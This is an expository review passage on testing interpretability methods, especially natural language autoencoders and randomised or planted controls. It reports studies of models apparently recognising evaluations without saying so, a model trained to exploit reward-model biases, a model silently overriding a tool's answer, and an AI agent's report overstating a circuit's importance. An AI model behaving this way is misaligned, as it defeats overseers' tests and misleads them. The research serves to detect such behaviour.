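Newer work often traces connections between learned features instead of whole attention heads and layers. An attribution graph does this for a single prompt. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), it describes a replacement model, which approximates the original with sparse features and keeps the attention patterns fixed. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of an edge from a feature s to a later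 feature or output t as

A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is how active s is and w is its effective influence on t. A feature with an activation of 3 and an influence of 0.5 contributes 1.5.

Because these weights describe the replacement model, researchers need to check them against the original. *DifFRACT* (2026), which builds such graphs for image generators, switched off one source at a time in the original model and compared the effects with the graph. The median rank correlation was 0.69 and 0.64 for two versions of FLUX.1, and 0.57 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

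Randomly shuffled weights would have a correlation of about zero, so these graphs do much better than that baseline. An untrained network is a harder control, because it also has features that affect its output, and an accurate tracing method should predict those effects too. A good correlation therefore shows that a graph describes the network's calculations, whether or not training produced them. To find out what training contributed, researchers would have to trace the same prompts through an untrained copy, with a replacement model trained on that copy, and compare the two sets of graphs.

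## Written explanations of a model's activations

A person still has to interpret a circuit or an attribution graph. Newer methods aim to avoid this step by giving an activation from the model under study (the target) to a language model, which describes it in English. Like attractive saliency maps, these descriptions can be convincing but wrong, because a language model can write a plausible account of almost anything. If the describing model can tell from an activation that the target is processing text about medicine, it can guess what else the activation might encode, and a reader can't tell those guesses from what it found in the activation.

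### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the best-known of these methods at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from copies of the target. The describer receives an activation h in place of a word's embedding and writes four or five snippets of text, z. The rebuilder reads only z and tries to reproduce h. Training minimises

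E‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt activation. The rebuilder learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions more likely if they lead to a small rebuilding error.

This objective doesn't require z to be true or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, a step called a warm start. Claude was told to say what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. A penalty then discouraged the describer from drifting from that style. Explained variance rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start to 0.6 to 0.8 after training.

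These figures rule out a describer that ignores the activation, because the rebuilder would then have no information about the activation and explained variance could not rise above zero.

But a description can identify an activation without being true of it, much as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. This is the main objection to natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026). *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post from the MATS research programme, tests it on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers trained one NLA in the usual way and another from a warm start in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false. The explained variance was 0.70 for the usual NLA and 0.68 for the other. A language model judged 7.6% of the usual NLA's claims plausible, compared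 with 0.7% of the other's. The usual NLA's share had been 21% after its warm start, and it fell as the reconstruction of activations improved.

Part of the reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token of the passage correctly. An NLA trained only on the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. Training did remove material that didn't help with reconstruction. When every warm-start summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, the describer dropped that sentence within the first 12% of training.

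Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 is much more accurate than these small ones. According to the same post, 64% of its claims about a passage's theme are plausible, compared with 28% of its claims about named entities and 24% about details. Yet its explained variance is lower, at 0.61. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that better rebuilding can accompany worse descriptions. In their NLAs for Qwen3-8B, scores for identifying a book's historical period and for naming a plausible method behind a maths answer rose over the first 100 training steps, then fell over the next 400 while the rebuilding kept improving.

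### Descriptions that need no activation

Before NLAs, researchers mostly tested methods for describing activations by asking them questions with known answers. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examined whether passing those tests required the activations. The paper calls information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs.

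The study covers two methods. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a prompt and has a copy of the target model, with no further training, continue the text. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all the tokens and trains the describer to answer questions about them. The benchmark questions are about facts such as the currency of a country mentioned in the input. The text-only baseline was an ordinary copy of the model that received the input text and the question but no activations. The table gives the average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

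| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

The text-only model did at least as well on average, even though it tended to give long answers and the scoring counted only the first 20 tokens. Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from Llama's activations. Answering questions about the recovered text again gave an average accuracy of 0.64. LIT's score could therefore have come from recovering the input and answering with the describer's general knowledge.

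The researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports and other attributes, and trained only the target on their biographies, to separate the describer's knowledge from the target's. When the attributes matched stereotypes suggested by the names, LIT identified the person's country 72% of the time. When the attributes were shuffled among the people, this fell to 3%. With made-up names and attributes, both methods scored zero on everything. The describers had not been trained on activations from these altered targets, which may account for some of the failure.

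The result of the reverse test is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues trained the describer, but not the target, on facts about the made-up people. LIT's average accuracy was 27%, about the same as the 24% it achieved when both were trained on them. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing explains some of this accuracy, but training the target on these facts seems to have made little difference.

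Li and colleagues conclude that the usual benchmarks can't show whether a description reveals anything about the target model beyond what is in its input, and that descriptions often reflect the describing model's own knowledge. They still consider such methods promising. Their results do not apply directly to NLAs, which are trained differently and do not answer questions.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) presents a related method, which trains a model to answer any question about an activation. The paper tests the model on information that is absent from the input text, which avoids the simplest form of the problem. However, *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that such oracles remain hard to evaluate because they may be reconstructing the text.

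### Three controls for a description

A text-only control gives the describer the input text instead of the activation and keeps everything else the same, including the training. It tests whether the activation adds anything. A description that does no better than the control may still be accurate, since a model often represents just what any reader would infer from the text, but it could have been written without the activation.

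A swapped-activation control tests whether a description depends on the activation. The researcher gives the describer an activation from a different input and scores the resulting description against the original input. Some claims will fit by luck, because a claim like "The text is formal prose" would be true of many passages. If 30% of theme claims fit a randomly chosen passage (an invented figure), only 34 of the 64 percentage points for the right passage would depend on which activation the describer received. Swapping activations between two passages on the same topic would be a stricter test, because it would expose a describer that gets only the topic from the activation and invents the rest.

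*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses a swap of this kind to test its method for ranking candidate concepts. It keeps the list of candidates fixed, replaces the activation, and checks whether the ranking changes. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a related check to NLAs, using analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". It combines the activations of the first three words and looks for the fourth in the description. Because "woman" alone might suggest "queen", the paper also reports results for only the analogies in which the third word's activation never produced the answer by itself. It concludes that the describer responds to how the activations are combined, not only to which concepts are present.

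The third control replaces the target's weights with noise and trains a new NLA on the resulting activations, to test whether the descriptions depend on anything the target learned. Random layers preserve much of the input, so the descriptions would probably still be accurate about the topic or the last word. The control is awkward to run because the describer and the rebuilder normally start as copies of the target, and a copy of a random network can't write English. Both would have to start from a trained model instead. A milder version removes one piece of the target's knowledge, as Li and colleagues did by using a target that had not been trained on text about their invented people.

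### The evidence for Anthropic's NLAs

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on five tasks in which they knew what an activation should contain. The NLAs' scores rose during training for all three Claude models studied, though sometimes only slightly. On a classification task, the Opus 4.6 NLA improved from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks, so they use the scores only to compare NLAs with each other.

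They also tested whether the describer was passing information to the rebuilder in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or shuffling their bullet points reduced explained variance only slightly, so the rebuilder mostly relies on what the words mean. Deleting true claims harmed the rebuilding more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show which individual claims were false. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

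| Control | Use in the NLA paper |
|---|---|
| Describer that sees only the input text | None reported |
| Shuffled or unrelated activations | Shuffled training pairs, but only to choose how strongly to scale the activation |
| Untrained or re-randomised target | None reported |
| Random vectors | Yes, in one steering experiment |
| Independent methods | Yes: SAE latents, attribution graphs, changes to prompts and searches of training data |

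The gaps matter most for evaluation awareness. The team took 50 tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description of any token indicated that Opus 4.6 thought it was in a test. This measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never said in its output that it thought it was in a test. Among 50 transcripts of real coding work, the measure flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. The share of flagged transcripts rose when the team steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

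Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that tracked only artificial wording or benchmark formatting would change in the same way. One description counted as showing awareness of testing reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which names a coding benchmark but could be a remark about the prompt. Noël's word-counting classifier separated test prompts from real ones almost perfectly, which shows how much a describer could infer from the text. In response to a similar concern, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their describer receives only one activation, so it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions than a model that rereads the whole transcript. Testing a describer that receives only the text would help show how much this restriction limits such inferences.

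### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it examined Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and before the prompt's most obvious cue, a mention of vodka. The team examined five transcripts that ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions mentioned the language the model later used and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. This is much like a swapped-activation control, because a describer that tended to mention foreign languages whatever the activations would not have named the right one each time.

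The pattern led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are good evidence that faulty data caused the behaviour, but weaker evidence for the descriptions' more specific claim that the model became convinced the user was really Russian.

In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer while reading the question. An attribution graph, which does not use the describer, supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the question and had more influence on the answer than the tool's result did.

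The random-vector control comes from a separate experiment, in which the user asks for an odd number but the system prompt rewards even ones. The team edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised, rebuilt the activation from both the original and edited versions, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than when the team added a random vector. Šekrst and Geld suggest that the added vector may work like an extra instruction in the prompt, in which case the result would not show that the description had captured a belief. The behaviour was also fragile, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

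*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined whether an NLA was needed to think of these explanations. Its four authors, three of whom had also worked on NLAs, described four behaviours from the NLA paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for hypotheses. For every behaviour, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. People who knew the causes wrote the descriptions, so the wording may have contained hints. Still, the result suggests that the NLA helped by favouring one hypothesis over others rather than by supplying one that nobody would have considered.

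Anthropic's other auditing test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the known biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. Auditing agents with an NLA could discover this motive without access to the training data, while agents with an SAE could not do so reliably. But the describer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained the same knowledge. NLAs for a later layer started from the same weights, but their explanations did not mention reward models, which is some evidence that the describer's explanations didn't come only from its weights. Giving the describer activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would be a more direct test.

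### When the activation adds something

The main experiment by Karvonen and colleagues is a text-only control on a practical task. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, reads a transcript and estimates whether a particular change to the prompt would change the target's behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 responses when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". Over 1,294 questions of this kind about Gemma, the predictor's AUROC was 0.814 with the transcript alone and 0.808 when it could also consult an NLA. Activation oracles and SAEs did not help either. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the predictor, adding the NLA lowered the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654.

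The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. Only three of the 479 cases in which the change mattered had a description that stated the cause. The test therefore counts against using NLAs to explain why a model did something, but it is weaker evidence about whether they correctly report what the model represents.

Bazzani and Mossing got a positive result with a weaker reader. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. For almost all 32 phrasings of the question, it was more accurate with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the document itself. So the descriptions contained information that the model could not report when asked directly. Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so an NLA can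 add less when the reader is a stronger model.

Even for Qwen3-8B, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the activation. The describer is a copy of Qwen3-8B with a lot of extra training in describing passages, while the model that was given the documents had no such training. A copy with the same training, given the document instead of the activation, would be a fairer baseline.

Models trained to keep a secret are a cleaner test, because the text never contains the answer. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), twelve models had learned to hint at a word such as "moon" without saying it. NLAs trained on the original models, which had no secret, named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. A reader might sometimes guess the word from the hints, but in similar models, Bazzani and Mossing found that descriptions mention it most often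 at the very start of a reply, before the reply has given any hints.

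## Choosing a randomised control and reading its result

Researchers have tested interpretability methods by randomising different things, and what they randomise determines what the result can show. Some replaced a network's weights with noise. Others kept the trained network and randomised the axes of a layer, the choice of components or part of the interpretability tool.

| Method | What researchers randomised | What they kept | What survived | Strongest claim the result permits |
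|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Upper layers of an image classifier | Lower layers, architecture, image | Nearly the whole map | The map cannot reveal a fault in the upper layers |
| Probe for sentiment | BERT's weights | Architecture, sentences, labels | Accuracy statistically indistinguishable from the trained model's | Beating chance does not show that training made sentiment readable |
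| MLP probe for an Othello board | All weights | Architecture, games | Little: 26.2% of squares wrong, against 1.7% after training | Training made the board readable |
| Single neurons | Axes of one layer | All the layer's information | About a fifth of the distinct concept detectors | Neurons in that layer match more of the listed concepts than random axes do |
| SAE descriptions | A transformer's weights | Architecture, and in some versions the embeddings or the size of the weights | Similar average scores | A high average score does not show that the model learned anything |
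| SAE directions | Decoder directions, frozen at or held near random values | Trained language model, trained encoder | Most of the description and probing scores | Those scores cannot validate the directions |
| Non-linear alignment map | All weights of a language model | Architecture, prompts, proposed algorithm | An IIA of 100% | A perfect match through such a map does not show that the model runs the algorithm |
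| Linear alignment map | All of BERT's weights | Architecture, sentences, proposed algorithm | An IIA below 0.40, against 0.87 to 0.95 after training | The match depends on training, but a rival algorithm may match too |
| Published circuits | Choice of paths through the model | Trained model | Lower faithfulness than the published circuits, at the sizes tested | The circuit is better than paths chosen without a search |
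| Natural language autoencoders | Nothing in the target model so far | – | Unknown | The descriptions help to rebuild activations, but how much they owe to the target's training is unknown |

### Matching the null model to the claim

Reinitialising every weight is the broadest control. It keeps only the architecture, the input and the method the same, so it shows whether a result depends on training at all. Suppose a probe for whether a city is in Europe reaches 90% accuracy on a trained language model and 60% on fully random copies. Training then accounts for 30 percentage points, but that gain could come from any part of the model.

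Researchers keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the transformer blocks to test whether the information was already in the embeddings. If the probe reaches 78% on these copies, the embeddings account for at least 18 of the 30 points. The remaining 12 are harder to interpret, because random blocks also destroy information. In the test with place names and Pythia, R² was about 0.45 on the embeddings and 0.38 after the random blocks. Trained blocks that passed the embeddings on unchanged would have scored 0.45, higher than the randomised control, without computing any geography. A researcher who wants to claim that the blocks compute something should therefore also compare the trained model with the embeddings alone.

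Training also changes the size of the weights, and larger weights tend to produce larger activations, which can affect any measure that uses a fixed threshold or adds up activity. Heap and colleagues controlled for this by replacing each trained matrix with noise that has the same mean μ and variance σ². The squared weights of a matrix with m rows and n columns add up to mn(μ² + σ²), so the noise has about the same overall size as the trained weights. But a trained matrix may stretch a few directions much more than the rest, and the noise does not reproduce this. A method could therefore distinguish the trained model from this control by responding only to the uneven stretching.

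A random rotation keeps all the information in a layer and changes only its axes. It suits claims about individual neurons but is useless for a linear probe that researchers retrain after each rotation. If Q is the rotation, the probe can rotate its weights in the same way, and

(Qw) · (Qh) = w · h

The new weights have the same norm as the old ones, so penalising their norm makes no difference. Every null model would score the same as the real one, and the p-value would be 1 whatever the model had learned. Distributed Alignment Search has the same problem because it learns its own rotation.

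Shuffling a probe's labels tests only the probe. Training the whole network on shuffled labels, as in the 2018 saliency study, produces a network that has learned something unrelated to the real classes.

Partly trained checkpoints are useful when the claim is about a particular ability. If a circuit carries out a task, it should be missing or incomplete before the model can do the task. A fully random network cannot test this, since it lacks every other ability too. The linear alignment map passed this kind of check on the largest Pythia model, where its accuracy roughly followed the model's own. A failure is harder to interpret, because a component may form before the model can use it. Most developers release only the final weights. According to *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models change during training, most circuit analysis covers a single model and often a single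 checkpoint.

Randomising the tool tests whether its training matters. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses an SAE to detect whether a language model has had supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The control replaced the SAE's encoder with 32,768 random directions and kept the average number of active latents at about 50. The change from fine-tuning was still 16.4 standard deviations from the variation between training runs. The detection is therefore still valid, but it is not evidence that the SAE's learned concepts are meaningful.

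That control used a single random dictionary, and one draw can mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) switched off random sets of attention heads as a baseline, then repeated this with eight more seeds. In OLMo 1B, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.40 percentage points, and the original draw was the median. In Pythia 1B, by contrast, the result depended mainly on the choice of seed.

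### Four ways an explanation can fail

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard call beating a random network "a low bar". They treat an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, such as what the output would be if a certain neuron were zero. The error of an explanation e is

L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

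where D measures how far apart the two answers are. Interchange-intervention accuracy is a special case. If the questions are swaps between inputs, and D is 0 for a matching output and 1 otherwise, then IIA is 1 − L(e).

They distinguish four kinds of failure. Estimation error means that L, or the explanation itself, changes with the sample of prompts, the random seed or the settings. It includes false positives from uncorrected multiple tests. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind has a large error, as with the linear probe that got 22% of Othello squares wrong when its labels were black and white. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations share the lowest error, as in the network with two pathways that do the same job. The last failure is a mismatch between measure and claim, as when a researcher shows that a probe can read sentiment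 from a network and concludes that the network computes it.

Random nulls are best at detecting mismatches, because they show how much of its score a method can get without the learned computation. They can also prevent some estimation errors, such as false positives from searching many features, if the researcher repeats the whole search on each null model. They don't show whether a circuit would change with new prompts. Testing that requires resampling the prompts.

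A misspecified explanation can easily pass a randomisation test. A probe with an R² of 0.2 would pass if probes of random networks never exceeded 0.1, yet it would leave most of the variation unexplained. Non-identifiable explanations can also pass. Both one-node circuits in the two-pathway network are perfectly faithful, so the test would give them the same p-value.

The four researchers consider non-identifiability the deepest problem. They suggest permitting fewer kinds of explanation, for example by limiting a probe's capacity, or asking more questions, usually through more targeted interventions. Asking fewer questions can't help, because an explanation that perfectly answers a list of questions also perfectly answers any part of that list.

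They ask researchers to do the following:

1. State the behaviour and inputs under study, the questions the explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error.
2. Report how much error remains in the chosen explanation.
3. Work out whether the evidence supports one explanation or several, and report the whole set if it supports several.
4. Give the uncertainty, including how the result varies with seeds, datasets and analysis choices.
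5. Test the claim against explicit null models.
6. State whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which assumptions and alternatives remain.

The notation is optional, but they want every paper to report its nulls, its uncertainty and the scope of its claim. They accept that a researcher could still choose questions that favour a preferred explanation. Reporting the choice at least lets readers treat it as an assumption.

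They also argue that these steps can take little compute. Testing a method that explains an already trained network doesn't require training another one. Several nulls need at most one forward pass, including random rotations of the residual stream, resetting one block, and shuffling labels or inputs. Resampling can reuse saved activations, and twenty null models can be enough.

This is true of probes and saliency maps, but less so of methods that need a lot of training themselves. Heap and colleagues trained each SAE on 100 million tokens, so twenty random models would require 2 billion tokens for every layer studied. Natural language autoencoders would require even more compute, since each one consists of two language models. For such methods, a few random models and a clear report of the gap may be the most that researchers can manage.

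### Objections to requiring a null

There is some evidence that these failures are faults of particular methods, which better methods could fix. DeepLIFT passed a test that similar saliency methods failed, and linear alignment maps did much better than non-linear ones. But the Dead Salmons paper argues that many of the proposed fixes, such as limits on a probe's capacity and random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies that researchers introduced one method at a time. Researchers also need some control to tell whether a new method is better.

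A more practical objection is that explanations should be judged by whether they help with real tasks. An engineer who finds and fixes a fault may not care whether the tool would also produce convincing output on a random network. Méloux, Dirupo, Portet and Peyrard share much of this view, but they point out that a test of usefulness also needs a baseline. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the effects of changing a prompt fairly well with a natural language autoencoder, but did no better than with the transcript alone.

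They concede the point for exploratory work, because their framework is for testing hypotheses and researchers who are still looking for one don't need a p-value for every idea. For instance, the mentions of Russian that led Anthropic to faulty training data were a useful lead without any test on a random model. But anyone who reports such a lead as a finding about the model is no longer just exploring, so the exemption doesn't apply.

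The hardest objection to answer is that an untrained network still computes something, which a method may describe correctly. Méloux and colleagues found valid explanations of untrained networks that happened to compute a logic gate, so an explanation that survives randomisation is not necessarily an illusion.

The Dead Salmons experiments partly meet this objection, because they measure how much better the trained model does than random copies. If an explanation survives randomisation, that counts against the claim that it shows something learned, but it may not count against the claim that it describes the network's calculation. Researchers should therefore decide, before running the control, whether a correct explanation would have to change when the model is randomised.

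Even if a network runs one particular algorithm regardless of what researchers can prove, as a realist may hold, identifying that algorithm still requires evidence that singles it out. Preferring the simpler of two equally good explanations often helps, but it cannot decide between two circuits that are exact mirror images of each other, because they are equally simple.

### Planting a known answer

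A negative control shows how a method behaves when there is nothing learned to find, but it can't show whether the method would detect something the model had learned. A saliency method that returns fresh noise each time passes the randomisation test, and a probe that always guesses never produces a false discovery. So researchers also need positive controls, where they already know the right answer.

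In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted defects in image classifiers and tested whether saliency maps and similar explanations revealed them. For the first defect, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting classifier told skies from bamboo forests with 97% accuracy in pictures without animals, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. A correct map should therefore highlight the background.

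All 15 methods did this to some extent. The team compared each map with a mask made from the same method's map of the background alone, with the animal's area removed. The structural similarity (SSIM) ranged from 0.78 to 0.98, while random noise scored almost zero. Guided backpropagation scored about the same as the plain gradient (0.82 and 0.83), although it had failed the 2018 randomisation test. But noise is a weak baseline here, because an edge detector would draw much the same background in both pictures and so might also score well without using the classifier.

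The maps were less helpful for detecting wrong labels. The team flipped 10% of the training labels and compared the maps of a mislabelled image with maps from a network that had learned the correct label. The SSIM was between 0.73 and 0.99, so someone looking at a map would have little chance of spotting the error. This makes the maps a poor tool for finding mislabelled data, though they could still be accurate, since a network may rely on the same part of a bird whichever label it has learned.

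The other defects were reset weights and unfamiliar inputs. When the team reset the weights, guided backpropagation and related methods again failed to respond to changes in the upper layers. To test unfamiliar inputs, the team gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on digits, animals or ordinary photographs. Some of the maps looked like those from a network trained on clothing, even though the pixel rankings in the two sets were mostly unrelated.

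Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use the maps. They asked 54 participants to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Each participant saw pictures of dogs with the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, then rated whether they would recommend selling the classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings for three of the classifiers were as follows.

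| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted defect | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the classifier trained with wrong labels, mainly because its predictions were wrong. They did the same, for the same reason, in the cases with reset weights and unfamiliar breeds. The maps mattered most for the classifier that relied on backgrounds. Most participants noticed that its maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended it. With integrated gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound classifier's.

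So a user can make the wrong decision even when the map contains the right clue. The researchers caution that people may have relied on the predictions because dog breeds are easy to check, and might behave differently on an unfamiliar task, such as reading a medical scan. The maps might have more influence there, whether or not they were correct.

Other positive controls in interpretability include transformers compiled from a known program, synthetic data with known features, and models trained to keep a secret. They have the opposite weakness to random networks, because a planted answer may be easier to find than what a model learns on its own. For example, the share of synthetic features an SAE recovers does not show how many features it would find in a real language model.

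### How often researchers run these controls

Apparently nobody has published a count of how many papers on the inner workings of language models include a randomised control. The nearest figures come from a review of explainable AI in general, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), which covers 361 papers from twelve conferences between 2014 and 2020. It cites only five papers (1.4%) that randomised a model's parameters, and three of them also randomised the training labels. About another 5% used synthetic data with a known answer. These figures are probably too low for today, since the best-known randomisation test appeared only in 2018. The review also left out appendices, where researchers often put such checks.

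Tests on users may be rarer still, depending on the literature surveyed. In the same review, 22% of the papers that introduced a method included a user study. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched a much wider literature by keyword and reported that 0.7% of papers had evidence from human evaluation.

For mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal calculations, there are only small audits of related practices. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten well-known papers and found none with a test that could have falsified its causal assumptions, though three had a partial check. They chose the papers deliberately, so the result is not an estimate for the whole field. They also weren't counting randomised controls, and their list of papers without a falsification test includes the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues,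 who trained an SAE on a randomised model.

Several recent papers call for such controls to become routine. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list missing sanity checks among the field's common pitfalls and recommend running each method on null baselines to check that its results get worse. They note that the field has no widely enforced standard, and their guideline doesn't specify how much worse the results should get. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists missing comparisons with random activations and other simple baselines among the field's problems.

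Researchers may run a control and then ignore its result. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, by rerunning their code. The most common inconsistency between claims and evidence was a missing significance test. In one of the agents' projects, switching off the proposed circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of switching off random components, but the project's report still presented the circuit as important.
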